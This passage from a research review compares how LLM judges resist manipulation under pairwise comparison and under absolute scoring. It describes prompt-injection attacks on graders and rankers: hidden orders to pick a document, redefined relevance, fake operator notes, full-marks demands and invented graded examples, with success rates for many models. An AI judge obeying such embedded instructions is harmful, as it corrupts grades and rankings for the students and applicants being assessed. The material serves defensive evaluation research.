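Another of their experiments suggests that absolute scoring need not be so vulnerable. They searched for attack phrases against UniEval, a model that other researchers had trained specifically to score summaries. The four-word phrase for overall quality lowered the mean score from 0.80 to 0.73 and worsened the average rank from 8.50 to 11.90. Only the fluency score was somewhat vulnerable, with an average rank of 7.26 after the attack. UniEval scores each summary on its own, yet it resisted the attack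 about as well as Flan-T5-XL did in comparisons. Training a judge for the task may therefore matter as much as the choice of format.

### Detecting the phrases instead

Raina and colleagues also tried to detect altered texts by their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Odd words at the end of a summary should raise perplexity. They measured it with Mistral and flagged every text above a threshold. Half the texts in the test set contained an added phrase.

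At its best threshold, the check caught 81% of the summaries altered with the four-word phrase aimed at overall quality, and 65% of the texts it flagged had been altered. Raina and colleagues considered the check fairly effective, but those figures imply that it also flagged about 44% of the unaltered summaries. The corresponding phrase for replies was easier to detect, but the check still flagged about 23% of the unaltered replies.

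A readable instruction is harder to detect with a perplexity check, because it can be ordinary prose. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested such a check against injected commands. It missed 45% of the simplest commands and 58% of those refined by an automated search. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) likewise concludes that perplexity checks catch only some kinds of manipulated text.

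Raina and colleagues considered comparison an effective defence against the most threatening attacks, even though it requires more computation. Their results support this view for the phrases they tested on Flan-T5-XL.

### Who has recommended comparison since

Maloyan and Namiot give the most direct later endorsement, advising organisers to prefer comparison to absolute scoring where possible. They tested injected commands on five judge models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and say their results confirm the finding of Raina and colleagues. This would be important evidence because it would extend the finding from optimised phrases to instructions, and from Flan-T5-XL to stronger models.

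Their published results don't establish it, though. None of their tables separates the two formats, and the example injections are all instructions to give a particular score, which a pairwise judge doesn't return. They counted an attack as successful if it moved a score by at least 2 points or changed the verdict in a comparison. They also report the rate of changed verdicts separately, and it is lower than the success rate (26.3% against 45.7% for their strongest attack on GPT-4). But a changed verdict counts as a success under their definition, so the lower rate may simply result from how they defined the two measures.

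Comparison is less prominent in later work by the same researcher. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), bases its main claims about protecting judges on committees of different models and several layers of defence.

*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review of automated legal grading, lists resistance to adversarial phrases among the advantages of pairwise comparison. It cites earlier work for this and reports no new test. It also describes comparison, as currently used, as better suited to leaderboards than to exams, because examiners must justify a grade and often have to mark against fixed criteria.

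Results for newer judges are more mixed. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, with both pairwise comparison and absolute scoring, and swapped the answers' positions in the pairwise runs. Repeatedly rewriting an answer for fluency and clarity helped it less in pairwise comparison than in absolute scoring. But the attack worked in both formats when the attacker could submit 25 versions and learn which style changes improved each judge's verdicts.

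## The case that scoring texts singly is safer

One argument for scoring texts singly is that when two texts meet the stated criterion equally well, they differ only in features that shouldn't count, such as tone or length. A judge model that has to pick a winner will tend to pick on those features. If it scores each text alone against the criterion, it can give both the same score.

The measurement models don't predict this. If a confident tone adds b to a text's perceived quality, it should add b both to the text's single score and to its side of each comparison. The argument therefore depends on a further claim, that judges give surface features more weight when they see two texts side by side. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) illustrate the idea in *The Comparative Trap* with a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two candidates for a research engineering post may favour Alice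 because she speaks more fluently, even though Bob has stronger technical skills. They cite psychological research from the 1970s in which people who compared options directly often focused on superficial features instead of evaluating each option thoroughly.

A sceptic can reply that b is the same in both formats, and that single scores are too coarse to show it. Much of the dispute depends on which of these explanations is right.

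### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi and colleagues tested four open judge models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 72 billion. In pairwise comparisons, the judge could choose either answer or declare a tie. The researchers ran each pair in both orders and combined the results. For absolute scoring, they averaged the possible scores from 1 to 7, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it.

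One test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. Tripathi and colleagues first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer in a more confident, wordier or more flattering style, and told it not to change the factual content, even mistakes. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, they counted a flip. The table gives the share of verdicts that flipped, averaged over the three styles.

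| Judge | Absolute scoring | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, about 35% of pairwise verdicts flipped, compared with 9% under absolute scoring. Style made little difference to these averages, and larger models were not consistently more resistant. Confident phrasing flipped 42.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's pairwise verdicts, the highest rate in the experiment, but only 7.0% of its verdicts under absolute scoring, the lowest.

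A rough calculation converts these rates into the size of the push. Suppose the answers' perceived quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation S, and every rewrite adds the same amount b. A losing answer overtakes its rival if the original gap was smaller than b, so

flip rate = 2Φ(b/(√2 S)) − 1

A flip rate of 35% corresponds to a b of about 0.64S, and a rate of 9% to about 0.16S. On these assumptions, style counted for about four times as much in comparisons as in single scores.

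Some of the flips may have had nothing to do with style. Tripathi and colleagues compared each rewritten answer with the original, not with a neutral rewrite, and any change of wording can reverse a close verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. Part of that instability came from random sampling and changes in answer order, which Tripathi and colleagues largely avoided by using probabilities and running both orders. A neutral rewrite would also have flipped some verdicts under absolute scoring, so the lack of one casts more doubt on the 35% figure than on the difference between the formats.

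### What a tie can hide

The other test used a modified version of IFEval, a benchmark of formatting instructions that a program can check. Each of its 400 prompts contained a question and three instructions, such as using bullet points or including a certain keyword. Tripathi and colleagues told the judges to assess only whether an answer followed the instructions. They started with answers that followed all three instructions and made confident, wordy and flattering versions that also followed all three.

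The correct verdict on such a pair is a tie. Absolute scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, while pairwise verdicts tied in only 2% to 7%, even though ties were allowed. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that absolute scoring correctly rated the answers as equal, while comparison produced a false difference.

However, a coarse scale can produce ties even when style has swayed the judge. In the example below, confident phrasing adds 0.6 points to answer B's perceived quality in both formats. The pairwise judge picks whichever answer seems better, and the absolute judge rounds to a whole number.

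| Perceived quality of A | Perceived quality of B | Pairwise verdict | Whole-number scores (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 4.8, rising to 5.4 | A, then B | 5 and 5, then 5 and 5 |
| 5.6 | 5.2, rising to 5.8 | A, then B | 6 and 5, then 6 and 6 |

Both pairwise verdicts reverse, but neither pair of scores does. For the scores to reverse, B would have to rise at least two points, from at least one point below A to at least one point above, and a push of 1 point or less cannot cause that. An experimenter who counted only reversals would wrongly conclude that absolute scoring was immune to the bias, which was equally strong in both formats.

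Rounding doesn't remove the author's advantage either. If perceived quality is spread evenly between whole numbers, a push of 0.6 raises 60% of scores by a full point, so the average gain is still 0.6. A push of 0.1 would leave 90% of equally good pairs tied, which is about what Tripathi and colleagues observed. A judge without noise that compared the same pairs directly would choose the restyled answer every time. Their matched answers had also followed every instruction and should already have scored close to 7, so a confident tone had little room to raise them.

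Other experiments confirm that tied scores often hide differences a judge can detect. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. When scoring, it could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. When comparing, it judged 3.9% to be ties. Among 3,662 pairs with tied scores where one answer had a higher reference rating, the pairwise verdict was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66% when the difference in quality was small to 94% when it was large.

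The same problem affects other judges. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scoring on a 5-point scale gave the better of two answers a strictly higher score in 50.1% of cases. Counting ties as correct raised the figure to 92.6%, so about 42% of the pairs had tied. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), many judges gave every text the same score. A change of tone could not have altered those scores, but they would have been useless.

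Some differences that a comparison turns up are not real, though. When Yagubyan's judges scored the answers singly, the average gap between the two answers in a pair was only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The same judges still picked winners in direct comparisons, and for 28% of the questions more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. A tie may be more accurate for pairs like these.

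### How far the objection holds

Weighted scores should largely avoid the rounding problem, because they reflect shifts too small to change a whole-number score. *TrustJudge* (2025) formally proves that taking only the most likely score can give two different assessments the same score even when their weighted averages differ.

Tripathi and colleagues say they used weighted scores, which would mean that rounding can't explain the gap between 9% and 35%. But they found ties, which they define as identical scores, in at least 85% of pairs, and weighted averages for two differently worded answers would rarely match exactly. They don't explain this. They may have rounded the scores or used the most likely score when they counted ties, and it is unclear whether they did the same when they counted flips.

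Their results for answers of unequal quality are harder to dismiss. For each prompt they also produced answers that broke one, two or all three of the instructions, and then made those worse answers sound more confident. The two larger judges had to rank the answer that followed every instruction above a worse one. They generally succeeded in both formats until the worse answer was made to sound more confident. Pairwise accuracy then fell sharply, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two instructions, while accuracy under absolute scoring barely changed.

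Coarse scores can't easily account for this. Suppose breaking an instruction lowers perceived quality by 2 points and a confident tone raises it by 0.6 in either format. The worse answer is still 1.4 points behind, so it should lose in both formats. If breaking an instruction lowers perceived quality by only half a point, the confident answer should win the comparison, but it should also tie or beat the better answer in many of the single scores. That would have lowered accuracy under absolute scoring, because Tripathi and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if it ranked the better answer first. The result therefore suggests that tone carried more weight, relative to the criterion, when the judge saw both answers.

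However, the task favoured absolute scoring, because a judge can check three formatting rules without seeing another answer. There is no such checklist for the quality of an essay's argument, and a second essay may help to show what a good argument looks like. The judges also gave their verdicts without reasoning at length first, and Tripathi and colleagues suggest testing whether such reasoning would help.

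### Moving up a leaderboard

Tripathi and colleagues also tried to improve the rankings of weak chatbots. They ranked the six chatbots in MT-Bench with Elo ratings, which, like the Bradley-Terry model, turn wins and losses into a scale. For absolute scoring, they treated the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner. They then rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots in a more confident style and repeated the judging. The three rose considerably under pairwise comparison but moved less under absolute scoring.

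The bottom three models differed between the two formats, which makes the contrast harder to interpret. They were GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B under comparison, and GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 under absolute scoring. GPT-4 was the most capable of the six, so the absolute ranking may be stable but is a poor guide to quality.

Pairwise comparisons can also contradict one another in a way that single scores can't. In a separate test, Tripathi and colleagues found that judges preferred answer A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

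### Polished answers that miss the point

Jeong and colleagues used existing pairs of answers instead of adding a style to an answer. Their adversarial set came from LLMBar, a benchmark of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but departs from it. For ordinary pairs, they used 1,131 human verdicts from MT-Bench. The table shows how often four OpenAI judges agreed with the human choice.

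| Judge | LLMBar, absolute | LLMBar, pairwise | MT-Bench, absolute | MT-Bench, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

All four did better with single scores on the adversarial pairs and better with comparisons on the ordinary ones. A fifth judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, did better with single scores on both, but its LLMBar result is uncertain because Jeong and colleagues report its pairwise accuracy as 48.6% in one place and 61.4% in another. Its accuracy under absolute scoring is also 61.4%.

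Guessing would give 50% on LLMBar. GPT-3.5 got 36% when it saw both answers, which means it systematically favored the wrong one, and 52% when it scored them singly, which is barely better than chance. Absolute scoring therefore made this judge less misleading, but still not useful. The advantage also shrank as the judges improved. It was 1.9 percentage points for GPT-4o, or six pairs out of 319, and current judge models are several generations newer.

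Ties affect these results less than they affect those of Tripathi and colleagues. On LLMBar, Jeong and colleagues used weighted scores for the judges in the table, so rounding can't explain why single scores did better there. On MT-Bench they used whole-number scores, which probably exaggerated the advantage of comparison. To check this, they used weighted scores on 358 other ordinary pairs, and comparison still won by 4 to 12 percentage points.

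LLMBar tests whether a judge can identify the worse of two answers when that answer is more polished. It doesn't measure how much an author gains by polishing an answer, because the two answers also differ in content. Still, it supports the claim that a direct comparison can distract a judge from the criterion, at least when the worse text is more attractive.

### Assessing each text before comparing

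Jeong and colleagues then examined why the pairwise verdicts went wrong. They asked the judge to list each answer's strengths and weaknesses before choosing, and read 100 of the explanations that ended in a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly identified what was wrong with the worse answer but gave it too little weight and chose that answer anyway.

Their remedy, PRePair, has the judge write a short assessment of each answer without seeing the other, and then choose between them with both assessments in view. On LLMBar, this raised pairwise accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini, but by only 0.3 points for GPT-4o. The average gain across six judges was about 11 percentage points. Jeong and colleagues report it as 24%, which is the average of the relative gains.

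Four of the six judges were less accurate when they explained their choice with both answers in view than when they gave no explanation. Another version used PRePair's format but let the judge see both answers while it assessed each one. GPT-3.5 then reached only 37.6%, so nearly all of its improvement with PRePair came from assessing the answers separately. This is the best evidence that seeing the rival text causes part of the problem.

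On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, PRePair stayed within about 3 points of normal comparison and remained more accurate than absolute scoring. It also adds little work when there are many texts to compare, because the judge can assess each text once and reuse that assessment in every comparison. A class of 30 would need 30 assessments on top of the 870 comparisons.

Absolute scoring is not immune to style, however, as the adaptively chosen edits of Yang and colleagues showed.

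### From style to instructions

Absolute scoring's advantage in these experiments depends on the judge measuring each text against the stated criterion. The judge is still trying to do this when a confident tone makes a text seem better, but not when it obeys an injected instruction instead. If the judge obeys a hidden sentence telling it to give full marks regardless of the criterion, scoring the text alone doesn't prevent the inflated score. PRePair has the same weakness, because the judge would also read the hidden sentence during the separate assessment.

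Style and injected instructions also differ in the size of their effect. On the rough calculation above, a change of style was worth about two-thirds of a standard deviation in comparisons, enough to decide close contests but rarely lopsided ones. An instruction that the judge obeys could make a text beat a much better rival. The 35% flip rate for style is therefore weak evidence of the rate for instructions in either format. These results also don't contradict those of Raina and colleagues, who tested optimised phrases, not style.

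Style experiments are more informative about injections that a judge reads but doesn't obey. A hidden sentence may praise the essay as well as demand a high mark, and a judge that ignores the demand may still be influenced by the praise. The praise works like the flattering and confident phrasing that Tripathi and colleagues tested, so it would probably help the essay's author more when the judge compares essays than when it scores each one singly.

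## How often injected instructions succeed in each format

Two studies tested injections on the same judge models and texts in both formats, with opposite results. In one, injections succeeded far more often against absolute scoring than against pairwise comparison, while in the other, absolute scoring was the more resistant format for most of the vulnerable judges. The remaining experiments each cover only one format, and their injection success rates range from almost zero to 100%, depending heavily on the judge model and the kind of instruction.

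### Two tests of both formats

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried 15 kinds of manipulation on four judges of machine translation. The most successful, which combined several kinds of injected instruction, worked in 94.6% of cases under absolute scoring and 51.1% under pairwise comparison. They concluded that comparison gives partial protection.

However, the two figures measure different things. The injected text was always a deliberately poor translation. Under absolute scoring, an attack succeeded if the score rose at all, after an adjustment for changes in the text's quality. Under pairwise comparison, it succeeded only if the judge failed to choose a good reference translation over the poor one. An injection with the same effect in both formats could produce this gap. Suppose the reference is 3 logits better and the injection adds 3 logits to the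 poor translation's perceived quality. The two would then look equally good, so the poor one would win half its comparisons, while nearly all of its single scores would rise.

The quality adjustment can also count a failed attack as a success. It subtracts any change in an automatic measure of how closely the text matches the reference, and adding an irrelevant instruction to a translation will often lower that measure. If the judge ignores the instruction and gives the same score as before, subtracting this negative change leaves a positive number, which is counted as a success. The pairwise figure may also be too high, because it includes cases in which the judge would have rejected the reference anyway.

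Li, Xu and colleagues also adapted the injections to each format, and each format needs its own prompt for the judge. In pairwise tests of one injection, changing only the judge's prompt raised the success rate from 37.5% to 96% on Mistral 7B, and from 0% to 73% on Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between the formats was 43 percentage points, so different prompts might have closed or reversed it.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) used the same measure of success in both formats. It mainly tested 14 decision models, which answer set questions about a text with probabilities and don't write anything. Subramanian took 300 pairs of answers in which one was known to be better and added a note to the worse one, telling the judge that it had passed a check and deserved to win. An attack succeeded if a judge that had ranked the pair correctly ranked it wrongly once the note was added.

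In the single-text format, the judge answered a checklist of about ten yes/no questions on each answer separately, such as whether it was correct and complete, and the answer with the better average won. The injected note reversed between 17% and 49% of the correct pairwise verdicts of nine models, and it succeeded less often with the checklist for eight of those nine. For the other five models, it reversed the verdict in less than 5% of pairs.

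For one family of models, Kev, Subramanian reports the note's success at three sizes.

| Model | Pairwise comparison | Separate checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Kev, 0.8 billion parameters | 23% | 42% |
| Kev, 4 billion | 32% | 24% |
| Kev, 9 billion | 36% | 16% |

The smallest model was close to guessing even without an injection, so its figures mean little. For the two larger models, the checklist was safer, and its advantage grew with model size.

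This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, and it favours judging texts singly, but its design gave that format some advantage. The note is a request to be chosen over a rival, which makes little sense when the judge can't see one. An ordinary overall grade may also be easier to push up than the checklist's average of ten narrow answers. When Kev-4B gave each answer a single overall grade, a plain claim of correctness with no request attached reversed 25% of its verdicts.

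The advantage also depended on the injection. A fake message from the system's operator succeeded against DReX-Max, one of the most resistant models, in 5% of pairs but in 22% of cases with the checklist.

Neither study directly compares the two formats on a leading general-purpose model. Subramanian tested injections on Claude and GPT models only in pairwise comparisons, and Li, Xu and colleagues report GPT-5 results only for absolute scoring.

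### Instructions that win comparisons

The highest pairwise success rates come from document ranking. In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) devised the two instructions that Yin and colleagues later retested. One orders the judge to choose the injected document, and the other redefines relevance in that document's favour. The replication used 4,096 pairs per condition, covered both orders, and always placed the instruction in the document that had lost. The table shows how often the injected document then won, or came first in a list of four, when the instruction was at the end of the document.

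| Judge | Pairs, order to choose | Pairs, redefined relevance | Lists, redefined relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 70.9% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 100% | 99.8% |

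Results on a second set of queries were similar, and the lowest rate for the order to choose was 88%.

When a document with an injected instruction wins nearly every pair, the quality of the documents barely affects the result. In the measurement models, this means the bias b exceeded nearly every quality gap between the injected document and its rival. Averaging over both orders would not have helped much, because the instruction worked in almost all pairs whichever document came first.

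Redefining relevance was less dependable, working almost every time on some judges and almost never on others. On Qwen3-8B, the same instruction succeeded in 27% of pairs in the original study and 8% in the replication. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to small variations in the computing setup, which suggests that the exact rate for any one model can easily change.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker must know something about how the judge works to use the order to choose, because it refers to a choice between two labelled documents. The redefinition of relevance doesn't require this knowledge, and they consider it the more realistic threat. A student who doesn't know whether the school scores essays singly or in pairs would have a similar problem using the order to choose.

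The documents were also short, averaging 56 words in the main collection. In other collections, the attacks worked best where documents averaged 50 words and less well where they averaged 292. Yin and colleagues suggest that a longer text dilutes the instruction, although the attacks did even worse in a collection that averaged 214 words. An instruction might succeed less often in an essay of several hundred words.

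Neither team scored the documents singly, so even a success rate of 99% in pairs doesn't show that comparison is the weaker format.

### Longer lists

Some success rates were lower when the judge ranked four documents at once. The instruction to choose the injected document put it first in 22% to 55% of lists on seven of the eight judges, and in 93% on Gemma-3-27B. But Yin and colleagues corrected an error in the original wording for lists, so this instruction differed from the one used in pairs. Redefining relevance worked in at least 92% of lists on the six larger models, as the table shows.

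Li, Xu and colleagues had one judge choose the best of up to ten answers. The attacks' success rate fell most sharply between two answers and three, and generally stayed lower as more were added. If an injection adds a fixed amount to an answer's perceived quality, that answer is less likely to beat two rivals than one, so the success rate could fall without the judge becoming more resistant. If the judge instead obeys an order to choose the answer, the number of rivals should matter much less.

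### Larger models and newer ones

Qian and colleagues concluded that stronger models are easier to hijack, and the replication broadly supports this. In the Gemma 3 family, the injected order to choose succeeded in 16% of pairs with 1 billion parameters, 61% with 4 billion, 96% with 12 billion and 99% with 27 billion. The 16% figure may be low partly because the smallest model struggles to follow instructions from anyone, including an attacker. Its rankings scored 0.23 on a standard measure of search quality, compared with 0.51 for a simple keyword search.

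There were clear exceptions. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the injected instruction to choose in 99.9% of pairs. The redefinition succeeded in 75% of pairs with this model, but in only 3% with the next larger Qwen3 model. Gemma-3-27B was less vulnerable to the redefinition than Gemma-3-12B.

Results for newer models point the other way. In Subramanian's pairwise tests, the note to the evaluator had these success rates against general-purpose models:

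| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 0.4% |

The figure for Opus 5.5 is about one verdict in 280. The note had the opposite of its intended effect on Haiku 5.5, raising its accuracy from 74.6% to 88.1%. Subramanian suggests that judges may treat such a note as evidence against the answer.

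The trends may conflict because models become easier to hijack as they get better at following instructions, until developers also train them to ignore instructions in the material they process. But the experiments also differ in ways that may partly explain the low rates. Subramanian told every judge to disregard claims about grading, and the injected note was milder than an order to abandon the task.

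The judges that ignored the note could still be influenced in other ways. Adding fake citations to an answer changed about 30% of the general-purpose judges' verdicts, including those of Opus 5.5.

### The unusual resistance of Flan-T5-XL

In the replication, one judge, Flan-T5-XL, hardly responded to either instruction. With the instruction at the end of the document, it chose the injected document in 4.4% of pairs when the instruction was a direct order to do so, and in 3.0% when the instruction redefined relevance. The same rates for Gemma-3-4B were 61% and 38%. With the instruction at the start, Flan-T5-XL's rates fell to 1.2% and 0.6%.

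Yin and colleagues link this resistance to the model's encoder-decoder design. Its encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions, which may make the model less likely to favour an instruction near the end. They did not test this explanation directly, but a smaller Flan-T5 model was about equally resistant. An unconventional design does not guarantee resistance, since a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each word, was as vulnerable as an ordinary model of similar size.

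The pairwise results of Raina and colleagues rest mainly on the same model. Their optimised phrases failed in comparisons, perhaps partly because added text rarely changes this model's choice between two texts. The results are therefore a poor guide to how judges built like Qwen, Gemma or Llama would behave.

Flan-T5-XL's absolute scores were easy to inflate, so general resistance to manipulation can't explain the difference Raina and colleagues found between the formats. The model's design might protect it only when it compares texts, but testing that would require trying the same injected instructions under absolute scoring.

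### Why a simple plea did worse

*Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) tested pairwise comparison on two judges with 3 billion parameters. A simple plea to be chosen reversed 5.1% of one judge's verdicts and 5.4% of the other's, far below the 88% to 100% success rate of the order to choose in document ranking.

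The kind of instruction probably accounts for part of the gap. The plea to prefer one answer left the judge's task unchanged, whereas the order used in document ranking replaced the task with a simpler one. The material and the models also differed. Maloyan and colleagues used chatbot answers rather than short search passages, with Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B as judges. They didn't vary the order of the answers, so position bias may have affected the result in either direction.

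Unlike most of the others, their experiment used random text of the same length as a control. The random text reversed 1.2% and 1.5% of verdicts, so the plea itself accounted for only about 4 percentage points. Without such a control, it is hard to tell whether the 3% to 4% success rate on Flan-T5-XL comes from the model following the injected instruction or merely from the presence of extra text.

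Maloyan and colleagues also tested strings that an automated search had optimised against the judge, which reversed 31% and 32% of verdicts. Comparison therefore offers less protection against optimised text than the Flan-T5-XL results might suggest. But the search had access to the judge's probabilities and the rival answer, which an ordinary student or job applicant would not have. Raina and colleagues gave the attacker a harder task because one phrase had to work on every text.

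### Essays and papers scored singly

Wanjura and colleagues ran the largest test of injection under absolute scoring, with roughly 40,000 gradings. They used 72 papers by university students and 72 much longer professional research papers. The rubric had five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The injection was either one sentence or a long paragraph demanding full marks, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. Each model graded every version of a paper ten times, including one with no injection.

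Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed its scores in any condition. GPT-5.2 sometimes raised its scores by a small but statistically significant amount, whether or not it reasoned first. On the longer papers, a paragraph-long injection at the beginning or in the middle raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 percentage points, while one at the end had no effect. Across these three model families, the average increase was 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10.

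Injected instructions led the older and smaller GPT-4o mini to raise its scores by an average of nearly 20 percentage points, or 2 points out of 10. Long injections had up to six times the effect of short ones on this model, and they worked best at the end of a paper.

To see how these averages affect ranking, suppose the true marks in a large class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A 2-point increase would lift an average paper above about 91% of the class, while a 0.26-point increase would lift it above about 57%. Wanjura and colleagues reasonably call the smaller effect negligible for most grading, although it could matter to someone just below a cut-off.

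Li, Xu and colleagues report that attacks on GPT-5's single scores succeeded 83% of the time, which doesn't necessarily contradict the result for GPT-5.2. The average adjusted increase was equivalent to only about 1.2 points out of 10, and under their adjustment, an attack can count as a success even when the score hasn't moved. Their success rate can therefore be high even when scores change little.

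### Short exam answers

Injections succeeded much more often in *Important** You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026), where the average success rate was 56.9% across five graders and three types of attack. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the score rose at all. They tested 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, each with 100 real student answers. The attacker could not see the question or the rubric, so the same injection had to work on any answer.

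One type consisted of instructions that people wrote by hand. The table gives the range of results across the study's four datasets. A negative increase means the injection lowered the average score.

| Grader | Answers whose score rose | Average increase, as a share of the score range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 40% to 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% to 91% | 20% to 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64% to 99% | 12% to 43% |
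| Qwen3-4B | 39% to 92% | 11% to 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% to 9% | −7% to 2% |

Several differences could explain why these rates look so much worse than the results for student papers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini are smaller, cheaper models than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Exam answers are also usually shorter than papers, so an instruction makes up more of the text. A grader that gives slightly different scores each time will sometimes raise a score by chance, and Li, Filippov and colleagues counted those increases as successes. Wanjura and colleagues graded repeatedly, which averages out much of this noise. But chance can't explain average gains of 40% or more of the score range.

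Absolute scoring doesn't protect a judge that follows instructions in the text it is judging. Llama-3.1-8B raised the score of every answer that contained a hand-written injection, and in pairwise comparison Llama-3.3-70B chose the injected document every time. The strongest models resisted simple injections in both formats. Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed its single scores, and Claude Opus 5.5 reversed only 0.4% of its pairwise verdicts. The models and injections differed, so these figures can't show which format is safer, but they suggest that the choice of format can do little to improve resistance to simple injections.

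Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted some types of attack better than others. Li, Filippov and colleagues also had a model write injections and refine them using the scores they received. These generally worked less well than the hand-written instructions, and again succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than 10% of the time. A third type of attack placed 32 invented examples of graded answers, all with full marks, before the student's own answer, without any explicit command. These resemble the genuine examples that teachers sometimes give an automated grader to show it how to mark. They raised the score Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave for between 20% and 72% of answers, depending on the dataset.

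Invented examples of answers receiving full marks are designed for a judge that gives marks. An attacker facing a pairwise judge would need invented comparisons instead, which Subramanian's injections didn't include. The low injection success rates for Claude models in pairwise comparison therefore don't show how well those models would resist invented comparisons.

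## What one injected text does to the fitted scale

Every comparison used to place an author's text on the scale includes that text and any instruction hidden in it. For this reason, the third view holds that the choice of format cannot by itself protect against injection. The Bradley-Terry model can be used to calculate how an instruction changes the fitted values, whether it pushes every verdict equally hard or decides some verdicts outright. The worked examples of both cases are calculated from the formula and are not published measurements.

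### A constant push looks like quality

Suppose an injection adds b logits to the quality that the judge perceives in text i, whatever the rival. Its chance of winning becomes

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i + b − s_j)))

The true value s_i and the bias b appear only as a sum, so an essay with a true value of 0 and an injection worth 2 logits has the same chance against any rival as an honest essay with a true value of 2. This makes s_i and b non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited win-loss data could not separate them. Thurstone's formula has the same problem, because it also depends only on the difference between two perceived values.

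More comparisons therefore narrow the margin of error around the text's apparent value, s_i + b, rather than its true value, s_i. If the bias b is 1 logit and the rivals are close to the apparent value, a 95% confidence interval contains the true value about 65% of the time after 10 comparisons, 39% after 20 and 0.1% after 100.

Analysts can estimate some biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys such extensions, including a term for home advantage in sport. Home advantage is measurable because the same team plays both at home and away. A judge model's preference for the text shown first is measurable for the same reason. An injected instruction, however, is present in every comparison involving its text, so an extra term could not distinguish its effect from the text's own value. To separate the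 two, analysts would need verdicts on the same text without the instruction, or outside evidence such as human comparisons.

### What happens to the other texts

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, and Fang and colleagues give two common ways to set it. The analyst can make the values sum to zero or give one chosen text a value of zero. If the values of n texts sum to zero, adding b to one of them raises the average by b/n, and the analyst has to subtract b/n from every value to restore the zero sum. The injected text then rises by b(n − 1)/n and each rival falls by b/n.

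In an example with five essays and a bias of 2 logits, essay E contains the injection. Its score rises by 1.6 logits, and each of the others falls by 0.4.

| Essay | True value | Fitted value | True rank | Fitted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | −0.7 | −1.1 | 4 | 5 |
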